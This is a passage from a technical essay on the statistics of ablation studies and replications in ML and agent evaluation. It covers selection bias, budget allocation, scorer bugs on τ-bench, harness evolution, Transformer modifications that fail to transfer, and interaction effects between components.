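The prediction intervals above are centered on 4.6 points, as if the winning note had been the only candidate. A forecast that allows for selection is centered on 2.05 points instead and, for 3,700 tasks, runs from about −1.3 to 5.4 points. A gain of 2.1 points in the replication would be less than half the original, but it is almost exactly what the developers should have expected and doesn't suggest that anyone made a mistake.

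Selecting results for their significance has a similar effect. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) estimated how often a published finding would be significant again in a replication of the same size. For a finding with p = 0.05, the probability was between 0.10 and 0.25 in experimental economics, psychology and social science. In economics, where the probability was highest, it was 0.40 at p = 0.01 and reached 0.80 only when p was below 0.00006. These estimates predicted the outcomes of real replications better than prediction markets had.

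Vu and Faridani also show that a successful replication is much more informative than a failed one. For an economics finding with p = 0.05, they put the probability that the true effect is close to zero at 0.16. A success lowers it to 0.02, while a failure raises it only to 0.21, because small replications often miss real effects. Ablations may have a different mix of large and small effects, so these figures don't apply to them directly. But the asymmetry applies to any replication with low power, including the one with 735 tasks.

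A failed replication should therefore be reported with its confidence interval. The result in the table's first row, 2.1 points with an interval from −1.1 to 5.3, is compatible both with a useless note and with one that adds the full 4.6 points. Averaging it with the original result would narrow the interval but bring back some of the selection bias. Van Aert and colleagues tested methods that combine the two studies while correcting the original for selection, and found them nearly unbiased. For the 274 findings, these methods gave combined estimates much closer to the replications than to the originals.

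### Thirteen predictions, one test

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fixed many predictions at once and reported all the outcomes. They asked whether language models can predict their own behavior, such as how often they abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back. They calculated the correlation between each model's predictions and its measured behavior. A correlation of 1 means the predictions perfectly track which situations produce more of the behavior, and 0 means they don't track it at all.

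Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 prediction methods on 12 model configurations. They divided the situations into a development set and a frozen test set, and chose each method's best settings on the development set. Before scoring any test predictions, they wrote down 13 expected outcomes, with numerical limits and the wording they would use if each one failed. They then opened the test set once. Nine outcomes held, one held in part, and three failed.

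One of the three failures was an add-one-in ablation. In the method it tested, a language model writes new scenarios from a general description of an evaluation, and researchers use the studied model's behavior in those scenarios to predict its behavior on the real evaluation. In development, showing the scenario writer the real evaluation questions raised the correlation by 0.22. On the test set, the change was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09. The test was precise enough to rule out a gain even half as large as the original.

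Choosing settings on the development data may have inflated the original figure. Blandfort and Pawar also note that the results based on the fewest situations changed the most, as they would if noise was responsible. The real questions did help when the researchers showed them directly to the studied model and asked for a prediction, raising the test correlation by 0.22 compared with a general description (interval 0.15 to 0.29).

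The second result that failed to replicate involved a subset, much like the coding agent's gain on long tasks. In development, models seemed to predict their own behavior better than other models' behavior, mainly on two evaluations, where the advantages were 0.21 and 0.17. On the test set, they were −0.11 and 0.03.

The third was an imprecise null result. The researchers expected larger models to be no better than smaller ones at describing themselves, and had set a margin of 0.05. The measured advantage was 0.02, but its interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so they reported finding no improvement rather than claiming that the two groups were equivalent.

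Nine out of 13 can't be taken as the success rate for ablations in general, because several of the predictions were loose upper limits. For instance, the correlation for a model's direct description of itself was predicted to be at most 0.17, and it was 0.03 in the test. Predictions that a specific addition helps, or that an effect occurs only in particular evaluations, were easier to get wrong.

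### A real effect that ten examples hid

A small exploratory set can also make a useful component look useless. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, studied AI memory systems that compress notes to save space. Compression tends to drop the words that mark a claim as uncertain, so a rumor can be stored as fact. Kwon wrote each claim in two forms, with its source and certainty either in labeled fields or in a bracketed aside. A model compressed both, and a reader model that had not seen the originals judged whether the uncertainty was still expressed.

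On the first ten claims, labeled fields helped by 3.7 points with each of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but both intervals included zero. Kwon concluded that there was no general effect. Kwon also concluded that model families differed, because some other models had shown a benefit in a wider set of runs.

Kwon then wrote fifty more claims on a broader range of subjects. Across all sixty, labeled fields helped by 15.8 points with Haiku and 15.3 with Sonnet. Haiku did better with fields on 37 claims, better with asides on two, and equally well on 21. Each model processed 360 pairs of notes, but six pairs shared each claim's wording, so Kwon resampled whole claims as clusters.

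Kwon attributes the false null to testing only ten claims, all from one kind of office work. The small number seems a better explanation than the subject, since office projects later showed the largest average benefit of any subject. Judging by the spread in the larger set, ten claims give a standard error of about six points, so a test that small would miss a true gain of ten points more than half the time.

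Kwon had written the fifty claims after learning that the choice of claims decided the outcome, and could have unintentionally favored claims that suited labeled fields. So Kwon wrote sixty more and publicly committed them, along with a two-part rule for judging the result, before running any of them. The rule required the difference to be significant in a test that counts how many claims favor each form, and the average gain to fall between 8 and 25 points.

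The replication passed both parts. On Haiku, the only model tested, labeled fields helped by 15.6 points, doing better on 38 claims and worse on one. The gain was only slightly smaller than the earlier estimate, probably because that estimate was more than six standard errors from zero and so was unlikely to be mostly luck. Kwon wrote both sets of claims to the same specification, so the result doesn't rule out some influence of Kwon's writing style.

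Kwon also ran an ablation on the first sixty claims to find out why the fields work. It gave different answers for the two models:

| Change to the note | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add labels | +9.7 | +12.8 |
| Remove the brackets | +6.7 | +12.8 |
| Put the uncertainty in full sentences | +12.5 | +0.6 |
| Add irrelevant text to make the note longer | +0.8 | −10.3 |

Researchers who ran the ablation only on Haiku would have concluded that full sentences were the main cause, but with only Sonnet they would have dismissed that explanation. Even the apparent harm from longer notes is doubtful, since its sign reversed under a second scoring method that used no language model. The registered replication repeated only the overall comparison, so it provides confirmatory support for the 15-point benefit, but the explanation for that benefit is still exploratory.

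### Dividing a fixed budget

The more runs developers use to confirm one component, the fewer they have left to try others. The formulas above show this tradeoff for the ten notes. During exploration, developers run eleven versions of the agent, one for each note plus the baseline. During confirmation, they run only the winner and the baseline, on enough new tasks to detect the winner's average true gain with 80% power.

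| Exploration tasks | Winner's true gain | Confirmation tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 points | 5,800 | 12,700 |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 3,700 | 9,700 |
| 400 | 2.4 points | 2,700 | 9,800 |
| 800 | 2.7 points | 2,200 | 13,200 |

Exploring with too few tasks tends to pick a weaker note, whose small gain then takes more tasks to confirm. Going from 200 to 400 exploration tasks therefore adds almost nothing to the total number of runs and yields a better note. The 400-task plan uses 45% of its runs for exploration. The best share would change with fewer candidates or larger differences between them.

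Developers increasingly leave such decisions to AI agents, and Karim and Keon tested how well agents make them. They built a simulated laboratory in which an agent searches among 160,000 candidates, each with a hidden true value. The agent gets 60 noisy measurements, in 15 rounds of four, and can use each one to test a new candidate or retest an old one. At the end, it chooses one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

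Karim and Keon split each agent's shortfall into two losses. The exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate that exists and the best one the agent measured. The selection loss is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it finally chose. They compared five models against a scripted rule that re-tests its current best candidate once per round and otherwise tries small changes to it. The table gives results for an artificial set of candidates, where the highest possible score was 8.76.

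| Agent | Measurements spent on re-tests | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Scripted rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 |

All five models ended with a worse candidate than the scripted rule did. Three re-tested so much that they rarely found good candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched almost as well as the rule but often chose a candidate because of one lucky reading. In 78% of its searches, it had tested its final choice only once.

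The heavy re-testers seem to have re-tested because they lacked new candidates to try. Giving them a tidy summary of their readings changed their share of re-tests by less than five percentage points, while giving them a list of ten untried candidates cut it by 18 to 31 points. Karim and Keon also replayed each of Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches and spent the last round re-testing the top candidates. This recovered only about a quarter of the selection loss, because four measurements could check very few of the dozens of candidates with a single reading. They suggest re-testing throughout the search instead of saving it for the end.

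The best share of measurements to spend on re-tests depends on how much the top candidates differ relative to the noise. On data from two real proteins, the best scripted rule spent at most 1% of its measurements on re-tests, because the top candidates differed by much more than the noise. Re-testing began to help only when the noise was about four times as large for one protein and eight times as large for the other. Late-stage ablations are probably closer to these noisier cases, since the candidates often differ by less than the noise.

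The results in this study were also clustered. GPT-6.1 Sol seemed to beat the scripted rule by 0.28 on one of the proteins, but it had named the same candidate in 12 of its 30 searches. When the researchers resampled whole candidates instead of searches, the interval around that difference widened to include zero.

These agents only had to choose a good candidate. A team that also wants to publish the size of the gain has to set aside some measurements for that, and this part of the budget can't be very small. Hu and Tang's 64-item audits removed the average bias from a search's reported gain, but a single audit was typically off by about six points.

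Developers can save runs by reusing items from the selection set when they have chosen the best of several systems on it and want to know whether a further update improves that system. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, point out that the chosen system's answers on those items are already on file. A reused item therefore needs only one new run, of the updated system, while a fresh item needs two, so 256 runs give 256 reused pairs or 128 fresh ones.

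Reusing the selection set is safe here because the old system's lucky score makes the update look worse, which is also why lock-in can occur. Chen and Li prove that a one-sided McNemar test on the reused items still keeps the rate of false upgrades within its stated limit, even if the candidate systems tend to fail on the same items. Their proof requires the recipe for the update to be fixed without using the selection set, so it doesn't cover an update designed after reading failures on those items.

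The saving also doesn't always matter much. In two experiments planned in advance, reuse did not lead to more accurate systems than an equally expensive test on fresh items, because most of the good updates were large enough for either test to detect. The argument doesn't apply to the ten memory notes. That test compares the winning note with the original baseline, so luck on the selection set favors the component under test, and the replication needs new tasks.

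## What can a held-out replication not establish?

Suppose the failure list passes the test in the sample plan, with a gain of five points on 800 new tasks. Selection can't explain a gain on new tasks, and chance is unlikely to, because a useless list would pass at most 2.5% of the time. The developers can reasonably expect the list to help again if they run the same two versions of the agent on more tasks of the same kind and score them the same way.

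The gain on the new tasks still has several parts:

new gain = component's own effect + unequal conditions + scoring errors + chance

Testing on more tasks reduces only the part of the measured difference that is due to chance. If the version with the component gets more computing time, or the scorer favors that version, the same advantage will appear on every new set of tasks. Even if the component does have an effect, that effect may differ in another system, and the developers may be wrong about what causes it.

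### More attempts or a better harness?

A component can raise the score just by letting the system do more work. Orcetra's longer running time would have helped it on any collection of datasets. Similarly, in harness evolution, an AI agent repeatedly reads the records of earlier runs, rewrites another agent's harness and tests the result. The score may rise because the harness is better, or because the search made many attempts at the same tasks.

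Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared these explanations in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and allowed each method five attempts per task. Harness evolution made each attempt with a successive version of the harness, while parallel sampling made five independent attempts with the original harness. Both methods could use unit tests, which check whether an attempt has solved the task.

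Harness evolution solved 69.7% of the tasks on average, while parallel sampling solved 82.0%. That comparison favors parallel sampling, which got credit if any of its five attempts passed the tests, while the evolved harness had to succeed in a single attempt. If any success among the five attempts counts for both methods, harness evolution reaches 79.0%, and the remaining gap of three points could be due to chance on 89 tasks. But evolving the harness raised the success rate of a single attempt only from 67.6% to 69.7%, so most of the benefit came from trying repeatedly.

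Harness evolution could still be the better choice if the improved harness worked on new tasks, because parallel sampling needs five attempts every time. Wang and colleagues therefore ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose a harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% with both the original harness and the evolved one. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. Doubling the number of search rounds for Claude Opus 4.6 did not help either. With only 34 test tasks, the experiment could have missed a real gain of several points, even though it averaged two runs for each of three models.

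A replication on new tasks can expose a harness that fits only the old ones, but it won't show whether a gain that persists comes from extra compute. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) tries to separate these causes for 11 models and three methods of harness evolution. In the 21 settings with a significant gain on the search tasks, overfitting explained 54% of the gain on average, and extra inference-time compute explained another 14%. New tasks should remove much of the gain from overfitting, but a harness that makes the agent work longer will do so on new tasks too. Detecting the effect of extra compute requires a baseline with the same budget, so the sample plan gives both versions of the coding agent the same token budget and time limit.

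Harness evolution did much better on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player must discover. Players score higher by completing levels in fewer moves. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed harness with one that the agent could rewrite while playing, allowing 2,000 moves per game. Across 25 games, the rewritable harness raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote small programs for jobs such as comparing two images of the game, and used each one about ten times.

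These results are good evidence that adapting a harness can help when a task is long, unfamiliar and rich in feedback. They don't show that a harness developed on one game would help in another, because each agent adapted its harness to the game it was playing. The limit applied only to moves in the game, so agents that wrote and ran tools may have used more compute.

### Repairing a baseline that barely works

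A large, repeatable gain can also come from a poor baseline. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) began with a search for a better harness around a small language model tuned on data about aging. The original harness gave the model very few tokens for thinking and answering. The search found a "rescue" that repeated any call that had used nearly all its tokens, this time with thinking turned off. The resulting gain held up on a second set of questions.

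A later audit showed why the rescue improved results so reliably. In a corrected re-evaluation of 556 questions, the original harness produced no readable answers. Turning thinking off from the start, an option the search had not included, worked about as well as the rescue and used less than half as many tokens. The rescue improved on the original harness only by repairing a problem that this simpler setting would have avoided.

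Xu and Chen found another weak baseline when they used the prompt optimizer GEPA with a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on questions about people's ages and survival. Two optimized prompts raised accuracy from 20.3% to 54.0% and 54.5% on the test questions, and by 30 and 32 points on a separate replication set. But giving every test question the same answer would have scored up to 53.9%.

On the survival questions, the optimized prompts led the model to answer "Yes" about 95% and 98% of the time, and its accuracy was close to that of always answering "Yes". The prompts did better than a constant answer when the model judged which of two people was older, but worse when it estimated an age group. In a later study of sentiment in financial news, GEPA's prompts clearly beat the constant answer. An optimizer can therefore find a real improvement, but a gain over a bad starting point is weak evidence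 of one.

Developers can add such checks to an ablation with little extra work. Scoring a constant answer requires no model runs, and testing a simple alternative setting requires one more version of the system. For the failure list, the developers might include an agent that simply retries after an error. If that agent matched the one with the list, the original gain would still be real, but the list would be harder to justify.

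### Errors that return with the new data

The original harness in Xu and Chen's case had a more serious fault. It sent the model the correct answer to each question, presented as the model's own earlier output. The replication used the same code, so it also sent the answer to every new question.

Xu and Chen then tested how often a replication would reproduce a known fault. They took a working evaluation, added six faults from the original project one at a time, and measured how much each fault distorted the score on two sets of questions. Before the main runs, they registered a claim for every combination of fault and model that the distortion would exceed five points in the same direction on both sets, and that the two distortions would differ by less than five points. If the claim held, a replication would have agreed with the faulty result.

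The claim held in nine of the 20 combinations they could evaluate, failed in four and was inconclusive in seven. In seven of the nine successes, the design largely determined the size of the distortion. For example, one fault counted every unreadable answer as "A", which raised the score by exactly the share of questions where the answer was unreadable and the correct answer was "A". The other two successes, which both involved an error in the answer key, are more informative. With Qwen3-14B, this error changed the listed answer for about a fifth of the questions and lowered the measured accuracy by 9.7 points on the first set and 9.0 on the second.

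The experiment shows that two datasets can agree closely even when there is a large error in both. Nine out of 20 is not an estimate of how often replications miss faults in general, though. All six faults came from one project, and the claim could fail simply because a fault hardly changed the score, which would not help anyone discover the fault.

In another case, a scoring error affected the comparison between systems as well as their absolute scores. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, studied τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers and update a database. To grade a session, the scoring function resets the database, carries out the reference solution, and compares the resulting database with the agent's. It doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. The benchmark's own first score is still correct, because the function records the agent's result before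 the reset. But Chen's harness then scored each session a second time, which compared the reference solution with itself, so an agent that only said goodbye could pass the database check.

When Chen replayed the recorded actions from 4,320 sessions on clean databases, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Twenty-nine of the 30 tasks lost at least one success, so a replication on other tasks would almost certainly have contained the same error.

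The correction also changed the order of the agents. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 33.6 points and fell from first place to third, while Qwen3.7-Plus lost 24.5 and rose from second to first. Their original gap of 0.3 points was within the noise. After the correction, Qwen3.7-Plus led DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by 8.8 points, with an interval from 2.0 to 15.6. In an ablation, this kind of error would tend to hide useful components, because the system would pass nearly everything with or without them.

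Developers can look for such errors by giving the scorer cases with known results. An agent that does nothing should fail, the reference solution should pass, and scoring a session twice should give the same result and leave the database unchanged. Chen built eight such checks and tested them on deliberately damaged scorers. They caught 54 of the 57 cases in which the damage visibly changed the scorer's behavior. The three they missed all involved a scorer that hid its internal errors. None of the checks detected a separate problem, in which the scorer accepted a wrong number because it contained the right digits.

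Such checks can also raise false alarms. Xu and Chen ran their set of checks on seven evaluations with no added faults, and one check gave a warning on all seven. Someone has to investigate each warning, ideally before the confirmatory run, so that its result can't influence the decision about what counts as an error.

### Other code and larger models

A gain may be real and correctly measured in one system but disappear in another. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested dozens of published modifications to the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. It rebuilt them in one codebase and compared them with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Those that did were usually small changes, used more parameters or computation, or had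 been developed in that codebase.

Those models are small by current standards. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise on models with 1.2 billion parameters, testing 19 newer modifications, including a few combinations. They used the same code, training data and settings throughout and scored each model by its average on 12 tests. They used the standard deviation across three baseline runs, 0.21 points, as the noise floor.

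Six modifications scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. Two of them, Softpick and HybridNorm, remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 19 tests. The evidence for HybridNorm is weaker than this suggests, because it comes from a single run and the significance calculation treats the noise estimated from three baseline runs as exactly known.

Zhao and colleagues then trained some of the models again with 3 billion parameters. The table gives the change in average test score, in percentage points. Plus signs in the names mark combinations of two modifications.

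| Modification | 1.2 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Sandwich Norm | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Selective Attention | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| QK-Norm + GeGLU | +0.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective Attention + QK-Norm | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

HybridNorm failed in all three attempts, each time between training steps 2,800 and 3,500, so an unlucky seed is not a plausible explanation. Its design is known to become unstable in deeper networks. More runs or new test questions at 1.2 billion parameters would not have revealed the problem.

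All seven promising modifications that finished training at the larger size beat the baseline, including two combinations whose earlier gains were within the noise. Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, so a low score by chance would have made every modification look better. But even the smallest gain was more than four times the standard deviation found at 1.2 billion parameters, so chance is unlikely to explain all the gains unless the noise is much greater in larger models. The smaller models were better for predicting which modifications would help than for ranking them. The order changed considerably, with Softpick falling from first to sixth among the seven.

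A search can also find changes that transfer well. *Primer* (So, Mańke and colleagues, 2021) used an automated search to evaluate about 25,000 Transformer variants with roughly 35 million parameters. Choosing the best of so many variants creates a large risk of selection bias, but the winning design also trained faster in two other codebases and on other text datasets. At 1.9 billion parameters, it matched a standard Transformer's performance while using a third as much training computation.

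To test Primer's individual changes, So and colleagues added each one alone to a standard Transformer and removed each one alone from Primer, in two codebases. Three changes helped every time, but one of them, a wider internal layer, was much less useful in larger models. Agreement between codebases at one model size did not establish a benefit at another.

The squared ReLU in Zhao and colleagues' table was another of those three changes. It replaced a plain ReLU, a simple function inside the network, in the work of So and colleagues, who found it highly effective. Zhao and colleagues' baseline already used SwiGLU, which works better than ReLU, so there was less to gain. Both results can be correct because the effect measured in an ablation depends on what the component is compared with.

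### A result on the wrong metric

A replication can confirm a harmless-looking result on one metric and miss a serious failure on another. With sigmoid attention, for example, validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, was only 2.4% above the baseline's, but the average score on the 12 tests fell by 16 points. Another modification, SSMax, had a higher loss, 3.0% above the baseline's, but its average test score fell by only six points.

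Ranking the failures by loss would also have put them in the wrong order. AttnRes, which changes how information passes between layers, raised the loss by 13% but lowered the test average by only six points. Zhao and colleagues found the mismatch mainly in modifications that change how the model combines information from different words. Loss can therefore be useful for judging many changes but misleading for others, and measuring it again on new text would not show which changes it misjudges.

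### Did the modifications get a fair chance?

An obvious objection to both audits is that the researchers did not tune the training settings for each modification. Standard settings come from years of work on models much like the baseline, so they favor the baseline. The earlier comparisons of a tuned component with an untuned baseline had the opposite bias.

Narang and colleagues replied that a useful change should work under a reasonable range of settings. They also argued that, if tuning were the main problem, the settings they used should have suited more of the modifications by chance. As a check, they tried 25 configurations of one design, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265, still above the baseline's 2.182.

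That experiment supports both sides. Tuning closed about 60% of the gap, so fixed settings can make a modification look worse than it is. But only two of the 25 configurations did better than the first attempt, and they did so by making the model slightly larger and cutting the number of times it repeats its main block from 16 to 2. Repeating that block is the central idea of the design, so the tuned version lost much of what made the design distinctive.

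Zhao and colleagues kept the settings fixed because tuning each modification would make the comparison unequal again. This is reasonable for testing whether a change will work in an existing training setup, but it doesn't establish the best performance each design could reach. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that HybridNorm might train successfully at 3 billion parameters with a lower learning rate.

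A fairer test of best performance would give every version, including the baseline, the same tuning budget, choose the settings on separate data, and compare the results on held-out tests. This would take a lot of computation. One run at 1.2 billion parameters occupied eight processors for about 16 hours, and trying ten settings for each of the 20 versions would require 200 such runs. Without such a test, the audits are better evidence that most of the modifications don't transfer easily than that they have no value.

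### Why one-at-a-time removal can mislead

An ablation measures a component's effect with the rest of the system in place. Suppose the coding agent has a memory note and a tool for searching its old commands. The table gives two possible sets of true success rates, in percent.

| Version of the agent | If the components overlap | If they need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 50 | 50 |
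| Memory note only | 58 | 51 |
| Search tool only | 57 | 50 |
| Both components | 59 | 60 |
| Loss from removing the note | 2 | 10 |
| Loss from removing the search tool | 1 | 9 |
| Gain from both together | 9 | 10 |

If the components overlap, the drops from removing each one alone add up to three points, but removing both causes a drop of nine. If each component depends on the other, the separate drops add up to 19 points, although the components together add only ten. Each removal eliminates nearly the whole joint gain, so adding the drops counts it twice.

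Statisticians measure this dependence with an interaction:

interaction = both − note only − search tool only + neither

The interaction is −6 points when the components overlap and +9 when they depend on each other. The loss from removing the note equals the gain from adding it to the bare agent plus the interaction. With overlapping components, the note adds 8 points to the bare agent, so removing it loses 8 − 6 = 2 points.

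Repeating the two separate removals on new tasks cannot show the effect of removing both the note and the search tool, because it tests only three of the four versions and leaves out the agent with neither. With a million new tasks, the developers would know very precisely that removing the note lowers the score by two points and removing the search tool lowers it by one, but they would still not know that removing both lowers it by nine.

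Developers need to run the fourth version on the same tasks. The interaction is the difference between two ablation effects, so it is harder to measure than either effect alone. In the sample plan, each effect has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the interaction has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the errors in the two effects are independent. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten components have 1,024 combinations. Developers can instead group the components that seem to do the same job and remove each group together.

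The Transformer results contain a possible example. At 1.2 billion parameters, Selective Attention gained 0.4 points and QK-Norm 0.5, but the two together gained only 0.2. At 3 billion, they gained 1.1 and 1.4 separately and 1.2 together. If the effects had added up, the combination would have gained about 0.9 points at the smaller size and 2.5 at the larger. The results suggest that their effects overlap, although most of these figures come from single runs, and the shortfall at the smaller size is only about twice its standard error.

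The ARC-AGI-3 experiment has a similar gap. With Claude Opus 4.8, adding a memory that the agent could rewrite raised the score from 43.3 to 59.3, and then adding skills and tools raised it to 77.5. Wang and colleagues did not test skills and tools without the memory. The agent used its memory about 17% less once it had skills and tools, so they may have replaced some of what the memory did. The 16-point gain from memory may therefore depend partly on adding it first.

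### A real effect with the wrong explanation

Even with the right versions, an ablation can more easily show that a component matters than why it matters. The failure list might help because it reminds the agent which commands failed, or because writing it makes the agent stop and review its work. Removing the list removes both the reminder and the review. The developers could separate the two explanations by having the agent write the list and then deleting it before the next step. If most of the gain remained, the information in the list could not be the main reason for it. In Kwon's comparison of two models, full sentences helped one but hardly affected the other, which is a reason not to assume that a replicated effect has the same cause everywhere.

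Chen ran a more elaborate test of this kind on τ-bench, using one agent that sometimes stopped making progress, a failure Chen calls collapse. In the retail tasks, the agent collapsed in 9.8% of sessions when its instructions were in English. Translating only the tool descriptions into Chinese lowered that rate by 9.2 points, only the policy by 7.2, and only the error messages by 5.3. Translating all three lowered it by 8.1 points. The separate effects could not have been additive, because they sum to 21.7 points, more than twice the original collapse rate.

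Length was one possible explanation, since the Chinese policy had only 36% as many characters as the English one. Chen added redundant text to the Chinese instructions until they matched the English length. The collapse rate changed by only half a point, and the interval included zero, so length does not seem to be the main cause. Chen had predicted that the error messages would matter most, because the trouble seemed to begin when the agent failed to find a customer's record. But the error messages had the smallest measured effect, although the experiment was not designed to rank the three documents reliably.

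The simulated customer's language is an even clearer example, because its effect reversed between two sets of tasks. Switching the customer from English to Chinese raised the same agent's collapse rate from 6.5% to 13.2% in retail tasks but lowered it from 9.7% to 4.3% in airline booking tasks. The two effects differed by 12 percentage points, with an interval from 7.7 to 16.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. From the retail results alone, the developers could naturally have concluded that Chinese messages confused the agent, and a replication on more retail tasks would probably have strengthened that mistaken belief.
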